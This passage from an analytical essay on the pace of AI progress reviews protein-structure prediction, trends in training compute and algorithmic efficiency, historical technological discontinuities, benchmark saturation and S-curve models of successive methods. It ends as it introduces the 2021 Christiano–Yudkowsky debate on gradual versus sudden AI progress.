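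Progress then slowed sharply. In 2024 the median score for contacts between chains was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This was a little better than in 2022, but the assessors thought slightly easier targets explained some of the gain. The highest achievable score is unknown but probably above 0.8. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate shapes. Antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult to predict, probably because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history to reveal which parts touch. The most successful group on these combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but results were still poor for three of the eight targets.

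The organisers wrote that "things seem to have stalled" in 2024. On that evidence, the acceleration on complexes "faded", but this label is provisional because it depends on one two-year interval. If the small gain in 2024 was real, "settled" might fit better.

Progress has been slower on other tasks. On RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, deep learning was no better than older methods in 2024, and the best scores had not visibly improved since 2022. AlphaFold 3 beat every group that entered at predicting the structures of drug-like molecules bound to proteins. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, roughly the accuracy chemists need, so about half of its predictions were good enough. But these were well-studied drug targets with similar structures already public, and accuracy falls sharply for new targets. Predictions of how strongly each molecule binds were poor. The best results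 had a rank correlation of 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

A shortage of data probably explains much of the difference. AlphaFold learned from decades of public structures of single proteins, and no other category has nearly as many examples. In 2024 the public archive released only 116 structures of RNA alone. A recent experiment on drug-like molecules supports this explanation. Drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their private structures without sharing them. In September 2026 the Russian business outlet Инк reported that the model then made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test cases, up from about a third before the training. The work has not yet gone through peer review, and outsiders cannot freely test the model.

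The 2026 round ended with a meeting in Rome. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their results. The article gives rankings without accuracy scores, so it can't show whether progress on complexes has picked up again.

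### One laboratory's leap and the pace of a field

In 2018 the second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly the average gain per round, and AlphaFold improved by about one average gain more. Another academic, Jinbo Xu, had independently published the idea of predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out. AlQuraishi guessed that combining Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program could have produced much of AlphaFold's gain by 2020. The first AlphaFold was thus perhaps two years ahead of a field that was already speeding up.

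AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead. AlQuraishi had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and judged that the next-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms, which he had not expected before the end of the decade. That would put DeepMind about eight years ahead of the academic trend, though the estimate rests on one expert's expectations. AlQuraishi credited the individual people on the team first, and then an organisation in which experienced specialists all worked on one goal. University groups, by contrast, have a constant turnover of students, who need results of their own.

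A new group's arrival in a field may bring only a one-off jump in progress. In 2018 AlQuraishi warned that a laboratory like DeepMind can enter a field only once. The warning came too early, since DeepMind's second leap was larger than its first. But AlphaFold 3 brought only a modest improvement on proteins, and DeepMind did not repeat its leap on RNA. The pace of 2018 to 2020 depended on plenty of data, a clear way to score predictions and years of academic groundwork, so it is weak evidence of how fast DeepMind or anyone else would progress on a different problem.

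For an advance to speed up the field, other groups must also be able to copy it. They could copy AlphaFold 2, and Nature's *After AlphaFold* quotes Zhang at the 2022 round saying that "everyone is using AlphaFold". DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained weights private, and it now allows only certain non-commercial uses. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes how AlQuraishi and others rebuilt the methods in OpenFold, partly with money from drug companies that didn't want to depend on Google.

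## The 2018 claim that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

AlphaFold 2 owed its leap mostly to its design, but many other systems of the 2010s used far more computation than their predecessors. In May 2018 OpenAI tried to measure how fast that input was growing. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later researchers with more data agreed that growth had sped up around 2010 to 2012, but found about one doubling every six months after that. The gap between the two estimates is bigger than it sounds:

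| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 months (the pace before 2010) | 1.5 times | 7 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 200,000 times |

### How OpenAI got the figure

OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 additions or multiplications a second, or about 10^20 operations. Where a publication gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it worked from the hardware and assumed that graphics processors ran at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the hardware method gives

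2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 = about 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Counting the operations gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

The chart covered fifteen systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That increase amounts to 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, the same rate as the line OpenAI fitted through all fifteen systems.

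OpenAI later corrected some of the post's other numbers. AI Impacts quoted the original version, in which compute doubled every 3.5 months and Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips), taken as a doubling every 18 months, would have produced only 12-fold growth. The current version gives 3.4 months for compute, and a two-year doubling and sevenfold growth for Moore's law. In 2019 OpenAI also added AI systems going back to 1959 and found that their compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The estimates for those older systems are accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

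OpenAI said it chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, but DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, used about 200 times less than AlexNet. A low early point like this steepens a fitted line, as a high late point does.

### What a larger sample changed

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. They left a few very large systems out of the second figure. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, some companies began training models with about 100 times the compute of ordinary ones, and compute for these larger models doubled about every ten months.

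Sevilla and colleagues fitted their own data over the same period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, to see why their rate differed from OpenAI's. All 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, or growth of about 9.5 times a year. Without the seven largest systems, the doubling time was 4.5 months, or growth of about 6.3 times a year.

The line fitted to all 31 systems ends in December 2017 at about 10^21 operations. A second line, fitted to the systems published after that date, starts twenty times lower, at 5 × 10^19. Without the largest systems, the gap is only fivefold. A few extreme systems at the end of the period had pulled the first line up, so extending it overstated how much compute typical systems would use next. The 95% interval for the 3.7-month estimate was 2.8 to 6.2 months, so even this sample, twice the size of OpenAI's, could not rule out a six-month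 doubling time.

AlphaGo Zero affected the trend most, because its games against itself took so much compute. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Had compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two models. A 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, put the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 at more than two years. AlphaGo Zero had made growth look extremely fast up to 2017 and then nearly flat. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master "single-handedly warp the trend".

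Google's 2016 translation system, like AlphaGo Zero, supported the steep slope. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 79 petaflop/s-days, about 13,600 times AlexNet's, which also works out to one doubling every 3.5 months. That estimate is uncertain, though. The published training run used about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI multiplied that by 32 because the version Google put into service was trained on far more text. Without that adjustment, the doubling time is 5.5 months.

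### The cost of keeping it up

Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that if compute kept growing at the reported rate, the largest experiments would quickly become unaffordable. *On AI and Compute* summarises Ben Garfinkel's more pessimistic view that if huge increases in compute had driven recent progress, that progress could not continue at the same pace.

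*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated what it would cost to continue the trend. At Google's rental prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If the trend held, a model at the end of 2021 would need over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. By October 2022 training one model would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the annual output of the US economy. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that last point would be delayed only until May 2027.

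Chip supply was also a limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025, training a single model on the trend would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They thought the slowdown might already have begun, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaflop/s-days that the trend predicted for its release date.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month pace could not last. By mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or some six million petaflop/s-days. Had the old trend continued, the largest run by then would have used about 10,000 times as much. They also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but those increases continued. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading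 language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

### Reaching the same score with less compute

Compute figures leave out improvements in how well developers use compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures these improvements by the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed score. If one network needs 100 units of compute to reach 80% accuracy and a later one needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold, even if neither sets a record.

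In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet, which reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and measured how much compute newer networks needed to match it. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months since 2012. Cheaper chips would have cut the cost by a further factor of 11 over those seven years.

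The reduction came partly from learning in fewer passes through the training photographs and partly from doing less work on each pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so it used 4.3 times fewer operations in total. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

The measured rate depends a good deal on training details. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes and gained another 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the measured saving would have been 30 times rather than 44. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their weights during training, which often increased the measured saving two to four times with little effect on final accuracy.

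Rates also differ between tasks and measures. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, fell about as fast as the compute needed to match AlexNet, and it fell faster for Go, the video game Dota and machine translation. Dorner's 11-month halving on Atari measures frames of play and doesn't include the computation spent on each one. Cost in dollars can fall much faster than compute. In a public contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy, the cost dropped from $2,323 to $12.60 through better methods, better use of the chips and lower rental prices.

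Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they call effective compute. That is nearly 23 doublings, of which compute supplied about 18, or four fifths. If compute had grown only fourfold a year over those six years, its share would be a little over 70%. Both shares depend on the assumption that savings measured at AlexNet's level also apply to the largest systems, which is uncertain. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two thirds of the past decade's improvement.

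### How much was a one-time catch-up

OpenAI's worked examples show how developers increased compute between 2012 and 2016. The translation system appears here without the 32-fold adjustment.

| System | Year | Chips | Speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Days of training | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 18 |
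| Google's translation system | 2016 | 96 | 8.5 | 9 | 420 |
| Xception (image recognition) | 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 880 |
| Neural architecture search | 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 5,400 |

Faster chips accounted for between a tenth and just over a quarter of the doublings in the three systems from 2016. The rest came from using more chips and running them for longer. The fastest chips in the table improved a little over fivefold in four years, compared with fourfold under a two-year doubling. If training runs had still used two chips for six days, as AlexNet's did, compute would therefore have grown only slightly faster than before 2012.

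The move from ordinary processors to graphics processors was also a one-time gain. Its size is hard to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues point out that some researchers had trained neural networks on graphics processors since at least 2006, and their data show training compute growing faster around AlexNet, without a sudden jump.

ImageNet's winners relied less on extra compute than the 3.4-month doubling time suggests. By OpenAI's count, the 152-layer ResNet of December 2015 used about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet, which works out to one doubling every nine months. Image recognition improved fastest before the much larger training runs of 2016 and 2017, so those runs can't have caused that improvement.

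Epoch AI's 2024 analysis tentatively attributes the fast early growth to experiments that, until about 2018, were small compared with the compute already available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. On this account, growth slowed beyond roughly 10^22 operations (about 100 petaflop/s-days) because developers then needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Among the ten largest models at any time, compute grew by a factor of 6.9 a year from 2010 to mid-2020, but by 4.2 a year after 2018.

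Those rates allow a rough split of the early pace into three parts. Growth of 6.9 times a year is 2.8 doublings a year. About 0.6 of these would have happened anyway at the pre-2010 pace, and about 1.5 more came from a speedup that lasted beyond 2018. The remaining 0.7, a quarter of the total, was temporary catch-up. With OpenAI's 3.5 doublings a year, the temporary share rises to about two fifths. The 6.9 figure includes two of the slower years, so the temporary share was probably more than a quarter.

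Language models went through a similar catch-up later. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they reached the scale of the biggest systems in other fields.

Training budgets kept growing after the catch-up, however. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. In 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Multiplying these last two rates gives roughly the fivefold yearly growth in compute, with spending accounting for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

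Growth in training compute for the largest runs slowed from a peak of at least seven times a year and settled at between four and five times, still far above the 1.5 times a year of the half-century before 2010. For notable AI systems as a whole, the faster growth persisted. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put it at 4.4 times a year from 2010 to 2025, a doubling roughly every six months. The long baseline makes this conclusion firmer than most of the others, although it rests on only 19 systems.

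Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the leading models could reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

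## What larger samples of technologies and benchmarks show

The estimate of how fast training compute had grown changed a lot when researchers looked at 123 systems instead of 15. The episodes described so far are also a small sample, and a biased one because they are famous. A few researchers have studied wider samples of AI benchmarks and of older technologies such as ships and explosives.

### Jumps in 38 technologies

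AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for moments when a technology leapt far ahead of its own past trend. The group expressed each leap in years:

jump = (new record − last record) / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

If a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the years that passed, a record that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a jump, so deep learning's leap in speech recognition, which only made up for a lull, would not count either.

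The group called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. For example, the energy released per weight of explosive had risen from about half to about twice that of TNT over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT, a robust jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

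| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 53% |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 39% |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 | 32% |

Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, image recognition up to AlexNet and computer chess, had a jump of ten years or more.

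AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, which skews its sample towards them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. It then studied the ones for which it could find data, without a formal selection procedure. AI Impacts acknowledges the skew and treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for technologies in general. It may also have missed some jumps because it studied some trends only over short periods, but this error is smaller.

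### One ship, three answers

The measured size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that appeared in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes, so it used the largest British warships as a stand-in. Their tonnage grew from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or one doubling every 163 years. The *Great Eastern*, at 22,990 tons, was 2.6 doublings larger than the 1855 warship, an increase that took three years instead of the roughly 420 expected at the old pace.

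This assumes that ships grew exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. But the warships' growth had been speeding up, and a hyperbola described it better:

size = k / (T − t)

Here t is the date, T is a fixed future date and k is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the predicted size becomes infinite at T. For the warships, T was in the late 1860s. On this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time. No ship of 1858, however big, could have been much further ahead, because the curve predicted arbitrarily large ships about a decade later.

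AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) finds eleven jumps in the warships' tonnage and six in their weight on the usual assumptions about the trend. If the trend is modeled as a hyperbola, neither measure jumps by more than ten years. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* independently estimated the ship's jump at about 40 years.

The hyperbola fitted past ship sizes better but predicted later ones poorly. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*. The choice of curve also matters for AI records. If the logarithm of a record was curving upwards all along, fitting a straight line to it will show a sudden break, while fitting a hyperbola may show nothing unusual.

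### Do jumps bring a faster pace?

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarised the same project and noticed that jumps often coincide with a new rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. She concluded that someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress, but called this a quick observation that needed checking.

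| Record | Rate before | Rate after | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book production in Western Europe, after the printing press | doubled every 104 years | doubled every 43 years | 2.4 |
| Airspeed, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Warmest superconductor, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Land speed, around the first jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

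Some of this overlap follows from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a record improves by 1 unit a year for decades and then by 20 units a year, with a new record every year. The first record at the faster pace represents 20 years of progress at the old pace, made in one year, so the formula gives a 19-year jump even though only the pace changed. With yearly data, any speed-up of elevenfold or more counts as a jump of at least ten years. The group also waits for two fast steps in a row before it treats the new pace as a trend, so the next record usually counts as a jump too.

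How often a jump brings a new rate depends on whether one counts trends or jumps. Of the 20 trends with a jump, 14 had one that coincided with a sharp change of rate. At most one of the 18 trends without a jump had such a change. But the 20 trends contained 88 jumps, of which only 14, or about one in six, are certain to have coincided with a sharp change of rate. Many of the others were small or stood out against a very unclear trend, so the share for clear jumps is probably higher, though nobody has published it.

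The project also did not count how long the faster rates lasted, and in its own cases some lasted for decades while others soon ended. The brightest artificial light grew about 0.5% brighter a year until the 1940s, then about 90% brighter a year for 65 years. The height of the tallest structure rose from 13 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century of Egyptian pyramid building, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The land speed record at one point rose at a rate of 164 mph a year, but it has stood at 763 mph since 1997.

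Grace also found that trends in a single attractive feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for other trends. A score on one AI benchmark is arguably closer to such a feature than to a measure of a system's overall usefulness, so individual benchmarks may well jump more often than AI progress as a whole.

### The shapes of benchmark records

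*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger sample for AI itself. It uses results from Papers With Code, a public website, for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. About half had results from three or more dates. To study how the best results improved over time, the researchers kept only the 654 benchmarks with at least five improvements spread over at least a year. Some of these use several scoring rules, so there were 1,079 curves, which an algorithm sorted by shape into three types.

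| Shape of the record | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little further gain | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 22% can't be read as the share of benchmarks where progress accelerated, because the team stretched every curve to the same height and length before sorting them. A record that rose from 60% to 62% over six years can end up in the same group as one that rose from 20% to 95% in a single year. The algorithm also used scores instead of halvings of the error, which makes late progress look slower. The team's own example of steady growth is ImageNet, but the contest's error rate, measured in halvings, clearly improved fastest between 2011 and 2015.

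The curves also provide little evidence about what follows a burst, because in the "burst" group the rise comes at the end of the record. A benchmark where a burst came early and progress then stopped would probably be in the "early rise" group instead. Ott and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of the flat stretch in that group: the methods stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the ceiling. Only the first is a real slowdown, and the sorting doesn't separate it from the other two.

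Missing results can also create apparent bursts. If nobody entered the intermediate results, a steady climb looks like a flat line followed by a leap. To check how complete the website was, Ott and colleagues sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers citing any of 20 data sets and found 14 that had set a record. That implies about 291 record-setting papers in the whole group, of which the website listed 95, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half.

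The study's more modest finding, that progress on individual benchmarks was irregular, with unpredictable bursts and plateaus, holds up better. In language processing, large improvements clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, as one would expect from the arrival of pretraining.

### Why tests seem to fall faster and faster

A well-known chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) seems to show acceleration across the whole field. It plots the best scores on popular benchmarks over time, with each benchmark's first result set at −1 and human performance at 0. Scores on the older benchmarks climb towards zero over many years, while those on the newest rise almost vertically. The paper says that machines used to take decades to pass human scores and now routinely do so "within just a few years".

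The chart would look much the same if the pace of progress had never changed. For example, on each of four invented tests, people have a 5% error rate and the best system's error rate halves every two years.

| Test | Launched in | Error at launch | Halvings needed to reach 5% | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | year 0 | 80% | 4 | 8 |
| B | year 4 | 40% | 3 | 6 |
| C | year 8 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
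| D | year 11 | 10% | 1 | 2 |

The time AI takes to reach human level falls from eight years to two because each new test starts closer to the human score. The chart doesn't show this because it places every first result at −1, whether the error rate was sixteen times the human rate or only twice.

Newer tests will probably start closer because strong methods already exist when they are created. *Dynatask* (2022) describes researchers creating a new benchmark once models do very well on the current one. The designers usually run the existing methods on the new test straight away, whereas the early results on an older test came from methods that were generally weak.

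Part of the apparent speed-up comes from some newer tests starting closer to the human score. ImageNet's first winner had an error rate of 28.2%, which had to halve about 2.5 times to match a trained person's 5.1%. Machines took about five years to get there. On GLUE, the gap at launch was only 1.2 halvings, and machines closed it in 14 months, more than four times as fast. About half of that difference came from the smaller gap, and the rest came from errors halving about twice as quickly. MMLU is a fairer comparison with ImageNet because it also started about 2.5 halvings from the human score, and machines took a little over three years to reach it. These are different tasks with human scores of uneven quality, but the speed-up looks far smaller than the chart suggests.

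The choice of tests can also exaggerate the trend. A chart published in 2021 could show AI reaching human level on a test launched in 2018 only if that took three years or less. On other tests of the same age, AI was still below human level. If the chart leaves those out because they are not yet well known, its recent lines will all be steep.

Test designers can also build tests that should last longer than older ones, even if progress speeds up. Kiela and colleagues presented the chart to argue for having people write questions against the current best model and keeping those that the model gets wrong and other people get right. On one collection built this way, models that scored over 90% on ordinary tests of the same task could not exceed 50% in the later rounds.

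### The missing base rate

None of these samples gives forecasters the share of speed-ups that last. AI Impacts found a sharp change of rate in 39% of its trends, which is probably too high for technology in general, and it didn't record how the faster periods ended. Ott and colleagues covered far more cases but discarded information about the pace of progress. The chart by Kiela and colleagues shows how long AI systems took to reach human performance on each benchmark, but the starting level of performance differed between benchmarks.

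Researchers could in principle make a better count by picking benchmarks by a rule that ignores their results, filling in the missing records, and measuring halvings per year over fixed periods before, during and after each speed-up. Many cases would still be undecided, because a speed-up brings a test to its ceiling sooner. The fastest accelerations would therefore be the hardest to follow, and a count that dropped them would be biased towards milder ones.

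## What the eight episodes have in common and where they differ

Nobody has a reliable base rate for how often speed-ups last, so the best available evidence is a comparison of the eight episodes. In the table, "error" means the gap between the record and a perfect score, and every pace is per year. The games row uses only Go because Atari has no record before 2013.

| Episode | Measure | Before | During | After | Fast phase | Outcome | What ended it |
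|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Halvings of error | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 4 years (2011–2015) | Settled | A general slowdown, which faulty and crowded pictures exaggerated |
| Telephone speech | Halvings of error | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 6 years (2011–2017) | Faded | Unclear; laboratories turned to general speech models |
| Face recognition | Halvings of error | 0.47 | 0.89 | Unknown | At least 5 years (2013–2018) | Unreadable | The mugshot test neared its ceiling |
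| Go | Elo points | 230 | 1,370 | 440 | 15 months (2015–2017) | Settled, on thin evidence | Unclear; DeepMind retired AlphaGo |
| Image generation | Halvings of FID | No record | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2 years (2018–2019) | Settled (GANs alone faded) | Larger GANs stopped helping |
| Language tests (GLUE) | Halvings of error | No record | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14 months (2018–2019) | Unreadable | Scores neared the test's ceiling |
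| Protein structure | Halvings of error | About 0 | 0.3, then 0.8 | Unknown | At least 4 years (2016–2020) | Unreadable | Predictions became as accurate as the experiments |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Growth factor | 1.5 | About 7 | 4 to 5 | About 8 years (2010–2018) | Settled | Developers had used up the spare compute within easy reach |

Some rows combine results from different tests. For face recognition, the earlier rate is for verification and the later one is for searches. For image generation, the two rates come from different picture sizes.

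In all six episodes where the pace after the peak was measured, it was between a quarter and four fifths of the peak pace. A slowdown was almost inevitable, because the fast phase is by definition the period when the record moved fastest.

Comparing the pace after each episode with the pace before it is more useful, but only four episodes have measured rates for both periods. The later pace was roughly two to four times the earlier one for ImageNet, Go and training compute (counting compute in doublings), while speech recognition returned to about its earlier pace. ImageNet's earlier pace is based on a single interval, and Go's later pace on nine months.

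### Patterns that most of them share

In six of the eight episodes, a new method displaced an older one. The exceptions are training compute, where there was no method to replace, and image generation, where GANs were already four years old when the fast phase began. Progress was often fastest some time after the new method arrived. ImageNet error rates fell by a larger proportion in each of 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, AlexNet's year, because researchers kept finding better designs for the new kind of network. One of those designs, the residual network, also helped in speech recognition, Go and protein prediction. Several episodes drew on the same few inventions, so they are not eight independent cases.

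Progress had plateaued before the burst in speech recognition, protein prediction and, more briefly, face recognition, and it had also slowed in Go programs. Training compute, by contrast, had been growing steadily for decades, and scores on the SQuAD language test were already rising quickly before BERT. ImageNet's earlier record is too short to tell whether progress had plateaued. A plateau makes the burst after it look larger, but that burst isn't necessarily just a recovery. The gains in speech and face recognition mostly made up for the earlier plateau, while protein prediction improved far more than specialists had expected.

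Unused compute was important in Go, image generation, language and, by definition, the compute episode, and it helped in image classification. It does not explain the protein leap, which took an ordinary amount of compute for such a problem. In speech recognition, the record error rate kept falling from 2015 to 2017 with roughly the same amount of training data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much unused compute mattered in face recognition.

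Five of the fast phases lasted between two and six years, counting two that may have run longer. These durations partly reflect how long progress was measured, because scores neared the test's maximum in three of the eight episodes and DeepMind stopped rating its programs in a fourth. Score ceilings hid the later pace of progress in face recognition, language and protein prediction, and have hidden it in image generation since 2024. A ceiling cannot explain the slowdown in speech, which also appears on harder recordings and with a corrected answer key. Training compute has no such ceiling, and its outcome is one of the clearest.

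### One S-curve after another

A method often improves slowly at first, then quickly once people learn to use it, then slowly again as it nears a limit. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

performance = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the limit, m is the date when the method reaches half of it, and k sets how steep the rise is. Early on, the curve looks like exponential growth. The percentage by which it falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the limit it has reached. At 5% of the limit the shortfall is 5%, which noise can hide, and at the halfway point it is 50%.

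When a new method replaces an old one, the record shows only the better of the two, so the new method's progress doesn't appear until it overtakes the old one. Methods can also stack, each multiplying the gains of the others. If three stacked methods each double a result every year, the result grows eightfold a year, then fourfold once one method flattens, then twofold once a second does, and stops growing when the third does. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves that, in the stacked case, growth is exponential until the first curve bends and levels off after the last one does. The paper fits such a model to METR's time horizons, with one curve for base models and one for reasoning, and concludes that if the model is right, only new breakthroughs can keep growth exponential. How soon the next breakthrough will arrive remains open, but two of the eight episodes give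 some idea.

In image generation and speech recognition, the data cover both the old method's levelling off and the new method's rise. GANs nearly stopped improving after December 2019. Diffusion models were behind at that point but improving fast, and they overtook GANs on ImageNet pictures about a year and a half later. Between 2019 and 2025 the best score from either method improved by a fairly even 0.3 to 0.4 halvings a year. In speech recognition, the older systems levelled off around 2004 and deep networks took over only from about 2011, so the best result barely moved for seven years and then improved quickly. The specialised deep networks levelled off too after 2017, and by early 2022 the commercial recognisers had still not caught up with them on this test.

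A series of S-curves, one for each method, produces steady progress only if the next method is nearly ready when the current one flattens. If the next method is late, progress plateaus and then jumps, and people call the jump an acceleration. The idea describes both patterns well but is much less useful for forecasting, because the current method's curve contains no information about when the next method will arrive.

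Real methods also improve less smoothly than the formula implies. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested a model in which performance jumps by an irregular amount and then stays level for an irregular time. Across 25 technologies in six markets, the model predicted better than the logistic curve, two other S-curves and Moore's law. A method that has been overtaken can also catch up again. *Demystifying Disruption*, a study of 36 technologies in seven markets, found that rival technologies can overtake each other several times and continue to coexist. The GAN revival of 2025, which matched a 2021 diffusion model on small images, is a modest example.

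Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that AI's waves are getting shorter. They analysed the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers and treated each noun as an idea. An idea counts as stable if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The number of living ideas followed an S-curve after AlexNet and a higher one after the Transformer. It later fell modestly below the first curve's limit and severely below the second's. Since large language models arrived, the curve has begun to bend down even earlier, although Lu and colleagues call the period after 2022 too short for a definitive claim.

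This evidence concerns the variety of research, which can shrink while performance improves. In 2013 most ImageNet teams switched to the same method, and the record then improved faster for two more rounds. The danger Lu and colleagues describe would come later, when the shared method stops improving and nobody has been working on an alternative. Diffusion models could replace GANs so quickly because some researchers had already been working on them.

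### Smooth progress or sudden jumps

Between September and November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length, in writing, over how to interpret this history. Christiano had earlier worked at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They debated whether very powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly, and kept returning to AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

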